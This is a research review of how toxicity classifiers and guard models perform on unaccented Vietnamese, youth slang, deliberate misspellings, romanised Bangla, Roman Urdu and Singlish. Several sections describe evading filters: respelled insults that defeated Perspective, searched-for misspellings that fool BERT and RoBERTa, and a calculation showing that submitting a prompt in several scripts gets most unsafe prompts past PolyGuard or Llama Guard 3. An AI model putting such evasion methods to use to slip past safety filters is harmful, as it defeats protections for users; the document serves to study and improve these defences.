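(The paper prints TwHIN-BERT's total loss as 12.99 points, but its own scores are 13.91 apart.)

The losses grow unevenly as more words lose their marks. ViSoBERT lost 2.23 points when the first quarter of the accented words had their marks removed, and 0.25 when the last quarter did. TwHIN-BERT lost the most between 25% and 50%. If JEV behaves like ViSoBERT, it loses more than 0.85 points per 1% of characters changed when the first few accents are removed, and removing diacritics would do more harm than teencode if both changed the same small amount of text.

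JEV may not behave like ViSoBERT, however, because Nguyen and colleagues appear to have removed the marks from the training comments as well as the test comments. They describe stripping the datasets as a whole, and their results on a second task, marking the abusive passages within a comment, support this reading. PhoBERT's score on that task fell by only 0.13 points when every accented word was stripped, but by 0.80 when a quarter were. A model trained on accented text should do worse on fully stripped comments than on partly stripped ones. Training and testing on the same stripped spelling could explain the smaller drop, because the model then has only one form of each swear word to learn.

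The 2023 experiment therefore seems to measure how well a classifier can learn from unaccented comments, while the 2026 one measures how classifiers perform when they haven't been trained on them. If so, ViSoBERT's loss of 3.90 points is encouraging for developers who can retrain their classifiers, but a poor guide to how a classifier already in use will perform.

ViSoBERT was trained on Vietnamese comments from Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, PhoBERT on Vietnamese Wikipedia and news, and TwHIN-BERT on tweets in more than 100 languages, including Vietnamese. Nguyen and colleagues credit ViSoBERT's smaller drop in performance to its training data. That is plausible, since comments include unaccented text, which is rare in encyclopedia articles, but the models also differ in size and tokeniser. The tokeniser doesn't fully explain the result either, because ViSoBERT's keeps "duoc" (for "được",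 "can" or "get") whole while PhoBERT's splits it, and the reverse is true of "mom" (for "mồm", "mouth").

PhoBERT's accuracy fell from 87.32% to 81.25%, slightly below the roughly 83% that a program would get by calling every comment clean. PhoBERT must therefore have wrongly flagged more clean comments than it correctly labelled abusive ones, so false alarms are part of the problem, at least for this model.

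The 2023 paper also tested the effect of converting teencode to standard spelling, which raised the three models' scores on ViHSD by less than half a point each. This agrees with the small teencode losses in the 2026 study, and the teencode in ViHSD came from real users. The gains could also be small because the conversion missed many of the slang words.

### What human readers make of unaccented comments

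A classifier's score on unaccented text is hard to judge without knowing how well people do on it. Ha and colleagues kept the original labels after removing the accents from the comments, and they don't report checking whether readers would still agree with those labels. Words such as "ban" become ambiguous without accents, so part of the measured loss may come from comments that people would also misread.

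The best evidence about human readers comes from the annotation instructions for ViHOS, whose comments come from ViHSD. Hoang and colleagues warned the six student annotators that unaccented comments "might trick annotators a little bit" and told them to reread until they understood. One example, which also lacks punctuation, needed several readings because "con ng" could mean either "crazy girl" or "the type (of human)". Another unaccented comment caused no difficulty.

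If an unaccented comment still made no sense after rereading, the students had to prioritise blatantly offensive words. This rule is sensible, but it means that on such comments, a classifier that only recognises obvious swear words will agree with the human labels more often than it should.

Hoang and colleagues report that a comment took 6.44 seconds to annotate on average, and that the two people who wrote the guidelines agreed with an F1 score of 0.86 on 600 comments. They give neither figure separately for unaccented comments. Missing accents clearly slow some readers down, but without separate figures it's unclear by how much, or how often readers get the meaning wrong.

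The same paper lists missing diacritics as one of 12 causes of the errors that PhoBERT and another model, XLM-R, made in detecting abusive passages, but not as one of the five major causes. This is consistent with the large losses in the other experiments. At most about one ViHSD comment in twelve is wholly unaccented, so a classifier can do badly on these comments even if they account for few of its total errors.

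### Guard models and refusals

No published study appears to have tested guard models or chat models' refusals on unaccented Vietnamese or teencode. The Vietnamese evidence covers only classification, mostly of social media comments.

Two recent benchmarks come close to testing Vietnamese without tone marks. For *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) built sets of short test sentences in Southeast Asian languages, each set checking one skill, such as telling hateful profanity from harmless profanity. They left out spelling variations to make translation easier. The paper states in one place that the Vietnamese tests include spelling variations, but in another that only the Singlish and Mandarin tests do, and the other Vietnamese tests already account for the full count of 22.

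*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) is closer to a guard model's work, since models must decide whether a user's request is harmful. For Vietnam, it reports one set of scores per model, with no breakdown by spelling. Among five general chat models used as classifiers, F1 ranges from 9.1 for the smaller Llama 3.1 model to 64.5 for the larger one. A paired test with unaccented prompts would be worth running on the larger model, but it would tell us little about the smaller one, whose score, like GLiNER's on ViHSD, is already too low to fall much.

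Even that would not measure refusals, and JEV's 16-point loss on ViHSD does not show how many harmful requests a chat model would answer.

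## Experiments with misspelled toxic text and youth slang

Researchers have tested classifiers on misspelled English abuse since at least 2017, mostly to study deliberate evasion. Early tests used edits the researchers made up, while later ones used spellings collected from real comments.

### Perspective in 2017 and 2018

Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores comments for toxicity, meaning rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017), Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues took nine insulting sentences from Perspective's demonstration website, such as "It's stupid and wrong", and slightly changed the spelling, spacing or punctuation of the insulting words. The average score fell from 85% to 14%. The lowest original score was 79% and the highest altered one was 20%, so a platform using any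 threshold between those two scores would have caught all nine originals and none of the altered versions.

Hosseini and colleagues hand-picked nine sentences, which is enough to show that a weakness exists but not how often it matters. They also observed that Perspective was "somewhat robust" when they changed the toxic words at random, though they give no figures. If so, accidental typos would have evaded the service less often than deliberate misspellings.

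Perspective also gave high scores to harmless sentences. Adding a negation, as in "It's not stupid and wrong", only lowered the average score to 76%. The scores seem to have depended more on individual words than on the meaning of the sentence, which would also explain why respelling one word had such a large effect.

In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) retested the same altered sentences on Perspective. The average score was 72%, and eight of the nine scored above 50%, so they concluded that Google had updated the service. But these sentences had been public for over a year, which made them the easiest to fix. A different combination of edits still brought all nine below 40%, the range Perspective labelled unlikely to be toxic.

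### Models that use words and models that use letters

The main experiment in the 2018 paper tests seven hate speech models from earlier research. Five take whole words as input, and two take sequences of one to five characters. A program altered only the hateful comments in each test set. The table gives the F1 score for the hateful class, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Input | Unaltered | Letters swapped | Numbers for letters | Spaces added |
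|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters (2 models) | 0.75 | 0.55–0.60 | 0.59–0.61 | 0.75 |
| Words (5 models) | 0.43–0.76 | 0.23–0.40 | 0.00–0.19 | 0.04–0.43 |

A word-based model has a fixed list of words and treats everything else as the same "unknown" word, so it can't distinguish a respelled insult from a respelled compliment by the word alone. A character-based model still receives the parts of the word that the respelling left unchanged.

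Unlike the Vietnamese experiments, these results show that the whole drop in score comes from missed hate, because the program changed only hateful comments and so could not affect the number of false alarms. A score of 0.00 means the model missed practically every hateful comment.

Subword tokenisers split an unfamiliar word into pieces instead of discarding it, so a collapse to zero is less likely with newer models. Jigsaw went further with a version of Perspective that works on bytes and has no fixed vocabulary. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) report that it outperformed strong rival models in tests that included code-switching and disguised spellings that people can still read.

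### HateCheck and its spelling tests

*HateCheck*, an English forerunner of *SEAHateCheck*, is also a functional test suite, with a separate set of sentences for each skill. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) chose its 29 tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people who deal with online hate in their work, and wrote 3,728 sentences for them. Eighteen tests contain hate and 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble it, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower." Five of the tests with hate alter spelling or spacing, for example by swapping or leaving out letters.

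For every sentence in the suite, including the misspelled ones, at least four out of five annotators agreed with the label. A classifier's errors on these sentences are therefore real errors, whereas some of the unaccented Vietnamese comments may have confused human readers too.

Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective, another commercial service called SiftNinja, and two versions of BERT trained on different collections of tweets. Weighting their results by the number of sentences in each test gives these detection rates for hateful sentences:

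| Classifier | Standard spelling (1,803 sentences) | Altered spelling (760 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 95% | 76% |
| BERT, about 25,000 tweets | 83% | 57% |
| BERT, about 100,000 tweets | 73% | 47% |
| SiftNinja | 7% | 13% |

In December 2020, Perspective missed about 5% of the hate in standard spelling and 24% of the hate in altered spelling. SiftNinja flagged so little that its score could hardly fall. The two columns contain different sentences, so differences in content may explain part of each gap.

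Perspective still handled negation badly, a problem that training on misspellings doesn't fix. It correctly classified only 3.8% of sentences like "No [group] deserves to die". This test used its identity-attack score rather than the toxicity score from 2017, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the fault looks much the same.

All the sentences with altered spelling are hateful, so these tests don't measure how often a classifier wrongly flags harmless informal writing. A classifier that flagged every misspelled message would score 100% on them while blocking many harmless messages.

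The follow-up suite, *Multilingual HateCheck*, also lacks harmless misspelled sentences. Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) wrote its 36,582 sentences in ten languages and used them to test a model trained on hate speech in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. Eight of the languages have hateful sentences with numbers in place of letters. In all eight, the model caught these more often than normally spelled expressions of strong dislike (93.5% against 82.9% in German, for instance). Misspelling is unlikely to make hate easier to recognise. The misspelled sentences may contain more obvious hate, or the model may tend to treat strange text as hateful. Only tests with harmless misspelled sentences could show which explanation is right.

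The suite also includes some romanised text. The model caught 60.9% of hateful sentences in Arabizi, compared with an average of about 87% across the 13 hateful tests in standard Arabic spelling. For Mandarin, it caught 76.5% in Pinyin, the standard romanisation, compared with about 83% in Chinese characters.

The Arabic comparison needs care because the model had no Arabic hate speech in its training data and flagged most of the harmless Arabic sentences too. It correctly labelled only 10.3% of the sentences that quoted hate in order to condemn it. The model may flag fewer sentences of every kind in Arabizi, harmless and hateful alike. The Hindi sentences are all in Latin letters, so the suite can't be used to compare them with Devanagari.

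### Spellings collected from real comments

People respell words in ways that a simple program would not, such as stretching a word for emphasis ("diiirty") or capitalizing part of it to bring out a second meaning. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected more than 600,000 such respellings by searching 18 million sentences for words that sound alike but are spelled differently.

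The researchers then checked how many machine-made respellings also occur in real comments. TextBugger, a program known for imitating human typing errors, produced 244 respellings of five common swear words, and 126 of these (52%) were each used by at least 50 people on Reddit. When it respelled a list of over 3,000 offensive words, only 7% of the respellings appeared in a collection of 34 million news comments. Two other programs mostly substitute unusual characters, and about 3% or less of their respellings appeared in each source.

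The other spellings may still be realistic despite these low figures. Even among the spellings that Le and colleagues took from real text, only 56% appeared in the news comments. Each distinct spelling also counts only once in the figures, however many people use it.

A synthetic spelling could still be a good test if classifiers handled it about as well as a real one. Le and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They had a program search each type of respelling for one that would get an abusive message past a classifier. The table shows how often the program succeeded against BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, averaged over three datasets.

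| Type of respelling | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-made typing errors | 83% | 79% |
| Collected from real text | 75% | 85% |
| Accents added to letters | 7% | nearly 100% |

Testing with machine-made errors gives roughly the right size of effect but ranks the two models in the wrong order. A developer who tested only with these errors would choose RoBERTa, which is weaker than BERT against the misspellings people actually write. Le and colleagues attribute this to capital letters, which people often use to alter a word and which this version of BERT ignores, unlike RoBERTa.

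As predicted, the added accents in the last row barely affected this version of BERT, which strips them from its input. RoBERTa keeps the accents, and the attack succeeded against it almost every time. When Le and colleagues stripped the accents first, the success rate fell to about 10%.

All of these rates come from a search for the most damaging spelling, so they measure how classifiers perform against a determined evader. A fixed set of real spellings is a better guide to average performance. In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2025) built such a set from altered spellings that people wrote and checked, and found that these differ in character from machine-made ones.

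How vulnerable a classifier appears also depends on which words a test alters. Aggarwal and Zesch, in *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, point out that earlier experiments often altered every word, which probably exaggerates the problem, or a single untargeted word, which probably understates it. They asked people which words in a post they would disguise. Detection systems were almost as vulnerable to these choices as to an attack that uses full knowledge of the model, so people evidently have a good idea of which words trigger a filter.

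People who type Vietnamese without accents drop them from common words like "không" and "bạn" as readily as from insults, without choosing which words to alter. Tests of deliberate misspelling therefore can't replace tests of ordinary unaccented writing, even when people actually use every spelling in those tests.

### Disguised Chinese and Korean

Chinese has many characters that sound the same, so a writer can swap one for another and readers can recover the message by sounding it out. *ToxiCloakCN* (2024) is a dataset of offensive Chinese sentences disguised in this way or by replacing words with emoji. It tests whether language models still recognise the sentences as offensive, and compares types of offensive content. Its premise is that regular users of Chinese social media easily understand such sentences, while automatic detectors can misclassify them as harmless.

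A homophone poses a different problem for a classifier than a typing error does. The substitute is an ordinary character with its own meaning, so the tokeniser has no unfamiliar word to break up and a spell-checker may find nothing wrong. Similarly, dropping the diacritic from the Vietnamese "ngủ" produces another real word, "ngu".

The effect isn't always large. In *Multilingual HateCheck*, the model caught 89.3% of hateful Mandarin sentences with homophones, above its average of about 83% in standard spelling. This is consistent with the premise of *ToxiCloakCN*, since the effect should depend on whether the insult relies on the replaced character or is clear from the rest of the sentence.

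Korean writing groups letters into syllable blocks, so people can disguise a word in more ways than by swapping its letters. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) introduces KOTOX, a dataset that pairs toxic sentences with neutral ones and includes disguised versions. The paper sorts the disguises into five classes based on features of the Korean language. Researchers can use the dataset to train and test models on detecting toxicity, recovering the original spelling, and rewriting toxic sentences as neutral ones.

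Pairing toxic with neutral sentences could fill the gap in HateCheck, because a classifier that flags everything oddly spelled will also flag disguised neutral sentences. However, a program generated the disguised spellings in KOTOX from written rules. The English results suggest that such a test can reveal a weakness but may rank classifiers differently from a test on real spellings.

### New meanings for ordinary words

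Young people also give new meanings to words that they spell normally. "Let him cook" can be sincere encouragement to a skilled player in an online game, or mockery of a poor one. A classifier that has learned what "stupid" means may not connect it with "stuipd", and correcting the spelling solves that problem. Spelling correction doesn't help with "let him cook", which the tokeniser already handles well. The classifier misreads the phrase because it learned an older meaning or can't determine which meaning applies.

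A paired test can't measure this failure either, because the phrase has no standard spelling to compare it with, so researchers have to ask people what it means. Some cases fall in between. The taunt "Is it acoustic", which plays on "autistic", replaces one real word with another that sounds similar, much as a Chinese homophone does. Vietnamese teencode such as "ko" is mostly respelling.

*Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of language models with young people. Generation Alpha means people born between 2010 and 2024. The study tested 24 people aged 11 to 14, 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four language models on 100 expressions from games, social media and videos. For each expression, they had to explain its basic meaning, how that varies between platforms, and how someone might use it to do harm. The table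 shows their scores as percentages, sorted by the last column.

| Group or model | Basic meaning | Context | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | 98.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 |
| Claude | 68.1 | 56.2 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4 | 64.2 | 52.3 | 38.4 |
| Moderators | 72.0 | 45.0 | 38.0 |
| Gemini | 62.4 | 48.7 | 36.2 |
| Parents | 68.0 | 42.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3 | 58.3 | 42.1 | 32.5 |

The models did about as well as the adults at recognising possible harm, and three of the four did better than the moderators on context. If each score is based on 100 expressions, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. Passing difficult slang from a model to a human moderator might therefore help little, unless the moderator is much younger than usual.

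The real gap between young people and everyone else is probably smaller than the roughly 50 points measured. Mehta and Giunchiglia scored the models' answers against interpretations that young people had validated, apparently the same 24 people aged 11 to 14 who had helped the researchers work out what the expressions meant. The young participants also saw screenshots from the platforms, whereas the models received each expression on its own, without the conversation needed to tell whether "let him cook" is mockery.

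The test of possible harm also differs from a classifier's job. The prompt asked the model to identify any potential safety concerns with an expression, so a model could do well by reporting concerns about every expression. A moderation system has to decide whether a particular message is abusive, and flagging a sincere compliment is an error.

In a further breakdown by type of risk, GPT-4 detected 72.4% of direct risks such as open bullying, 45.6% of masked risks, and 38.2% of risks that arise because an expression has changed its meaning. The other three models also did best on direct risks and worst on changed meanings. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the main table, where GPT-4's overall score for possible harm is 38.4%. For the overall score to be that close to the score on the hardest type, nearly all the expressions would have to be of that type, but the paper puts only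 43.4% of them in its category for changing meanings. The order of the three types is therefore more believable than the exact figures.

Translation systems also misinterpret slang. Ishita and Mamidi (2025), in *The Evolution of Gen Alpha Slang*, had four systems translate over 100 slang terms from English into Hindi, and attributed around 89% of the errors to misunderstood cultural meanings. One system translated "basic", in a remark about a dull outfit, as "fundamental". Another typical error was translating "GOAT" ("greatest of all time") as the animal. A classifier that makes the same mistakes would take some insults literally, though these systems weren't screening for abuse.

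Commercial moderation services have a similar weakness with adults' language. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five widely used services and found that all of them missed too much hate expressed in coded messages. The services also flagged too many posts that argue against hate, a fault that HateCheck had found in Perspective more than four years earlier.

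*Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025) studied language that young people themselves find toxic. It found that GPT-4o and GLM-4 showed more promise as detectors when they received details such as a person's age and gender and the source of the remark. Platforms often have some of this information, but using a child's age and gender to judge messages raises privacy questions.

No one appears to have repeated the Generation Alpha study with current models. They would probably score higher on the same 100 expressions, if only because the expressions and their explanations have been online since 2025. A fairer repeat would collect new slang each time and measure how long a model takes to recognise it. Mehta and Giunchiglia report that parents recognised only 31% of expressions less than three months old, but give no such figure for the models.

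## Classifier benchmarks that compare native script, Latin letters and mixed languages

Paired tests work for comparing scripts because a program can rewrite almost any Bangla sentence word for word in Latin letters. If a classifier catches fewer of the same insults in Latin letters, either it handles that script worse or the program garbled some of the insults. Paired tests don't work for slang such as "let him cook".

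### One Bangla prompt in three forms

In October 2026, Kabir and colleagues published a paired test for Bangla. They took prompts from five safety datasets and a collection of product reviews, and set aside 2,049 of them for testing, 698 safe and 1,351 unsafe. Every prompt appears in Bangla script, in Latin letters, and code-switched with English, Hindi or Urdu.

In one of the safe prompts, a customer complains about a product's durability and asks, "How should I ask the seller for help?" The romanised question, "Bikretar kache kibhabe sohayota chaibo?", keeps every word. In the code-switched version, "seller কাছে কীভাবে for চাইব?", the program has replaced "sohayota" ("help") with the English word "for", so a reader would have to guess what the customer wants from the seller. Kabir and colleagues maintain that the conversion preserves the prompts' meaning, which is not quite true of this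 example, but they acknowledge that nobody checked the converted prompts by hand.

The code-switched prompts also keep the remaining Bangla words in Bangla script and put Hindi and Urdu words in their own scripts, so the Bangla benchmark tests romanisation and code-switching only separately. People who mix languages online often do both at once. According to *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026), casual Hindi-English messages are mostly in Latin letters.

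### Six language models as classifiers

Kabir and colleagues had six chat models label each prompt as safe, offensive, harmful or severe. The table shows the percentage of unsafe prompts each model labelled safe.

| Model | Bangla script | Code-switched | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4 | 47.3 | 49.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2 | 46.8 | 60.7 |
| Command A+ | 49.2 | 57.9 | 87.8 |
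| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8 | 55.5 | 61.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 54.4 |
| TigerLLM | 47.6 | 49.6 | 67.4 |
| Mean | 47.0 | 49.1 | 63.4 |

Romanisation raised the mean by 16.4 points, while code-switching raised it by only 2.1. Part of the romanisation increase comes from Command A+, which labelled 91.7% of all romanised prompts safe and so had practically stopped classifying them. Without Command A+, romanisation still raises the mean by 12 points, from 46.6% to 58.6%.

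Gemma 4's results hardly changed on romanised Bangla, so a model can cope with it. Its size doesn't explain this, because Llama 4 Maverick has more than ten times as many parameters and got 10.5 points worse. TigerLLM got 19.8 points worse, even though its developers built it for Bangla.

The paper opens with a prompt that all six models flagged in Bangla script but five labelled safe when it was code-switched. The averages show that this is unusual. Code-switching lowered macro-F1 by about the same amount whether the inserted words were English, Hindi or Urdu (1.8 to 2.6 points), and Kabir and colleagues found little difference between lightly and heavily mixed prompts.

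The gap between written forms is more reliable than the 47% starting level. Fixed rules converted each dataset's categories into the four labels, without anyone labelling individual prompts. For example, every prompt in the "Mental Health" category of XSafety, one of the five safety datasets, became "Harmful", and every prompt under "Ethics and Morality" became "Offensive". Some prompts in these two categories may be innocent questions, and XSafety supplies 520 of the 1,351 unsafe prompts. A good classifier would call an innocent question safe in every written form, so such prompts would raise all three averages and make the gap between them look smaller than it is.

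The instruction to the models also named the four levels without defining them, which makes the exact label hard to pick. The models gave the correct label to only 12.3% of severe prompts in Bangla script. They labeled another 47.5% "Harmful", but a filter would presumably still block those. The more serious error is that they labeled 34.1% as safe.

Most of the models are small or fairly old. In another part of the study, Kabir and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to grade chat models' answers. Both are newer than the OpenAI and Anthropic models tested as classifiers and might well do better on romanised text, but the study doesn't measure this.

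### Counting the labels that flip

Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the correct label for 52.4% of the 2,049 prompts in Bangla script and 45.6% of the romanised ones. Because the prompts are the same, one can also count how many flipped from correct to wrong or from wrong to correct. These counts are worked out from the published percentages, so they may be off by one:

| | Correct when romanised | Wrong when romanised |
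|---|---|---|
| Correct in Bangla script | 871 | 203 |
| Wrong in Bangla script | 64 | 911 |

McNemar's test uses only the 267 prompts that flipped. If the script made no difference, a flip would be equally likely in either direction, like a coin toss, and about 134 prompts would flip each way. The test measures how far the real split is from an even one:

(|203 − 64| − 1)² ÷ (203 + 64) = 71.3

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only one time in 20, so it almost certainly doesn't explain the 71.3. For Gemma 4, about 64 prompts flipped from correct to wrong and 49 from wrong to correct. That gives a value of 1.7, which is consistent with chance.

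A label that changes between scripts isn't always dangerous. If a model calls a severe prompt "Severe" in Bangla script and "Harmful" in Latin letters, the test counts an error, but a filter might block both versions. McNemar's test also doesn't measure effect size, and with enough prompts even a trivial difference would be statistically significant.

Average scores don't show how often a model changes its label when only the written form of a prompt changes. This happened on 9% to 31% of prompts, depending on the model and the form. Every model labelled fewer than half of the prompts correctly in all three forms.

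### Three guard models

Kabir and colleagues ran the same prompts through three guard models that cover different languages. Meta's Llama Guard 3 supports eight languages, according to a comparison in *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025). PolyGuard supports 17, including Hindi but not Bangla (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025, *PolyGuard*). IndicGuard is the only one of the three whose developers describe training it on Bangla. *IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes using Google Translate to translate safety data into ten South Asian languages and does not mention romanised text.

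The table gives percentages. Severe prompts are the most dangerous of the unsafe ones, such as requests for help with serious crimes.

| Guard | Written form | Unsafe prompts missed | Severe prompts missed | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | Bangla script | 32.7 | 16.2 | 2.3 |
| PolyGuard | Romanised | 60.4 | 44.5 | 5.6 |
| IndicGuard | Bangla script | 30.3 | 16.4 | 10.6 |
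| IndicGuard | Romanised | 62.9 | 51.5 | 4.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Bangla script | 57.3 | 36.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Romanised | 51.8 | 36.9 | 19.8 |

PolyGuard and IndicGuard missed about twice as many unsafe prompts in Latin letters as in native script, and about three times as many severe ones. Code-switching lowered the score of each of the three guards by less than three points.

The columns for severe prompts and false alarms matter because the overall miss rate counts 314 offensive prompts as unsafe, although they don't ask for harmful help. Letting those prompts through may be correct, but letting a severe prompt through is an error.

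When Bangla prompts were romanised, the share of unsafe prompts that Llama Guard 3 missed fell from 57.3% to 51.8%. It caught about 74 more unsafe prompts but also flagged about 131 more safe ones, and its detection of severe prompts didn't improve. It was apparently more likely to flag romanised Bangla in general. A platform that switched to it for the lower miss rate would wrongly flag one in five of the safe prompts, most of which are customer complaints.

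IndicGuard did the opposite, flagging fewer prompts of both kinds, safe and unsafe. PolyGuard flagged more safe prompts and fewer unsafe ones, so changing its threshold wouldn't fully fix the problem.

Training on Bangla seems to have made surprisingly little difference. IndicGuard scored an F1 of 0.88 on Bangla prompts and 0.89 on English ones in its developers' own test. Yet PolyGuard, which had no Bangla in its safety training, did nearly as well as IndicGuard on the Bangla-script prompts here, and both guards failed on the romanised ones. A guard reported to support a language may therefore handle only one way of writing it. Kabir and colleagues trained their own classifier on all three written forms and got much better results, which a later section examines.

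IndicGuard's false-alarm rate is also higher than its developers' figures suggest. Bramhecha and colleagues report a rate of 0.00% on XSTest, a set of 450 English prompts that includes many harmless ones that sound dangerous. But their percentages are consistent with each other only if they counted 449 of the 450 prompts as unsafe. The 0.00% would then be based on a single safe prompt, whereas the 10.6% in the Bangla test is based on 698.

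Someone who wants to evade a guard can try a prompt in all three written forms. PolyGuard classified all three correctly for 53.8% of the full test set. Given its error rates on safe prompts, this means that at least one form got past it for between 65% and 67% of the unsafe prompts. If its misses in the three forms were independent, the figure would be about 83%. The romanised form alone got past it for 60.4% of unsafe prompts, so trying the other two adds little. By the same calculation, at least one form got past Llama Guard 3 for about 73% of unsafe prompts, even though no single form did so for more than 60.1%. Llama Guard 3 misses different prompts in different forms, so its lower miss rate on romanised text offers little protection against someone who tries more than one form.

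### An Urdu study that seems to disagree

*Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, August 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It found that five language models were more consistent on Roman Urdu than on Urdu script.

They collected about 4,400 posts from five datasets. Three datasets are in Urdu script, one is in Roman Urdu, and one mixes Roman Urdu with English. Each model labelled every post as hate, offensive or normal, translated it into English, and then labelled its own translation. "Label instability" is the share of posts that received two different labels. The "missed-in-Urdu" rate is the share that a model called normal in the original but hateful or offensive in English. Both are percentages of all posts:

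| Model | Label instability | Missed in Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9 | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 18.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.6 | 9.9 |

The two small open models were much less stable than the three larger commercial ones. However, most of the label changes were not missed abuse. Posts that GPT-4o flagged only in English account for 2.4 of its 18.0 percentage points of label changes. In the rest, it either switched between "hate" and "offensive" or flagged the original but not the translation.

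The missed-in-Urdu rates can't be compared with the 47% to 63% in the Bangla study, though they look far better. If a model flags 40 of 100 posts in English and passes 4 of those 40 in Urdu, its missed-in-Urdu rate is 4%, because the rate is a share of all 100 posts. Yet the model has missed a tenth of the posts it flagged in English. The rate also leaves out harmful posts that the model passes in both languages.

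Translation quality also affects the results. Kara-Isitt and colleagues retested the three commercial models on 125 posts with two outside translation systems. Instability was between 12.0% and 15.2% with Google Translate, close to the rates with the models' own translations, but between 19.2% and 24.8% with NLLB, an open system. Some of the instability therefore comes from poor translations rather than from the models' difficulty with Urdu.

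All five models changed their labels least often on the Roman Urdu and mixed datasets. This doesn't refute the Bangla result, because the Roman Urdu and Urdu-script datasets contain different posts. The Roman Urdu posts come from the dataset published with *Hate Speech Detection in Roman Urdu*, and the Urdu-script posts come from three unrelated collections. If the Roman Urdu posts are more blatant, or more obviously harmless, their labels would be stable in any script. Researchers collected the mixed dataset to study emotions, so many of its posts may be easy to recognise as normal.

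The study also compares each post with an English translation rather than with the same post in Urdu script, and it measures consistency, not accuracy. A model that misreads an insult in Roman Urdu will probably mistranslate it too, and may then call both versions normal, which would count as perfect stability. Kara-Isitt and colleagues found 1,216 posts that human annotators had labelled as hate but all five models called normal in the original. They suspect that some of those labels are wrong, but a measure of consistency could still miss many hateful posts.

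Models might still find Roman Urdu easier than romanised Bangla. Kara-Isitt and colleagues suggest that Roman Urdu shares more words and tokens with English than Urdu script does, though GPT-4o's tokeniser uses slightly more tokens for Roman Urdu than for Urdu script. They call the pattern "suggestive rather than conclusive". Converting the Urdu-script posts into Roman Urdu and labelling them again would settle the question for these five models.

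### Code-switched text compared with English

Kumar and colleagues, who developed PolyGuard, compared guards on English prompts and on code-switched versions that mix several languages. On the mixed versions, PolyGuard's F1 fell from 94.1 to 88.6 and MD Judge's fell from 91.2 to 50.0, while Llama Guard 3's stayed at about 80.

These losses are larger than most of those in the Bangla test, probably because they are measured against English, the language that guards handle best. Another dataset in the same study supports this explanation. PolyGuard scored 87.9 on its English version, 83.0 on the full translation and 85.1 on the code-switched version. Nine of the other ten systems also did best on English and worst on the full translations. For a guard that works best in English, a code-switched prompt is harder than an English one but easier than one wholly in another language, so whether code-switching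 appears to hurt the guard depends on which of these researchers compare it with.

*Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tests mixed-language text written entirely in Latin letters, which the Bangla benchmark leaves out. The researchers mixed English with Hindi, Bangla, Gujarati or Tamil and had native speakers rate how natural the results were. They then gave 19 language models seven tasks, including deciding whether a text is toxic.

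Toxicity detection was one of the two tasks with the lowest accuracy. Averaged over all seven tasks, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model than those in the Bangla test, fell from 68.7% in English to 61.2% on the most heavily mixed text. Current models may therefore have a smaller version of the same weakness. But the English and mixed texts differ in language, script and amount of mixing, so comparing them can't show how much of the loss comes from Latin letters.

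Das and colleagues also conclude that accuracy falls as mixing increases. Their measurements make this hard to test for toxicity. They aimed for 25%, 50% and 75% mixing, but the toxicity texts scored 0.85, 0.81 and 0.98 on their mixing index, so the 25% and 50% levels are nearly the same and in the wrong order.

### Singlish

Singlish is an everyday form of English in Singapore that borrows from Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. Its speakers write it in Latin letters, so there is no native script to compare it with. Chua, Tan and colleagues (*Lost in Localization*, 2025) introduced RabakBench, a set of 1,341 Singlish texts with translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They tested 13 moderation systems on it, including several newer guards that the Bangla study didn't test.

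| System | F1 on Singlish |
|---|---|
| Perspective | 37.8 |
| DuoGuard | 42.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 |
| WildGuard | 78.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 79.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 81.7 |

Since 76.6% of the texts are unsafe, a program that flagged everything would score 86.7, more than any system in the table. A high score therefore doesn't show that a guard can tell safe Singlish from unsafe. Perspective's low score is more informative, because it means Perspective missed about three quarters of the unsafe texts, unless its flags were less accurate than random ones.

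Guard models also produce false alarms. Singaporeans say "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is the city's metro) to express frustration, but Chua and colleagues report that most guard models classify the phrase as a serious sign of self-harm.

RabakBench has no version in standard English, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from Singlish. Chua and colleagues compare its scores with those that developers reported on English benchmarks. WildGuard, for example, averaged 86.1 on the English benchmarks and 47.3 on RabakBench. But the RabakBench figure is an average over four languages, and WildGuard scored 78.9 on Singlish and 2.3 on Tamil. Most of its apparent difficulty with Singapore's languages therefore comes from languages other than Singlish.

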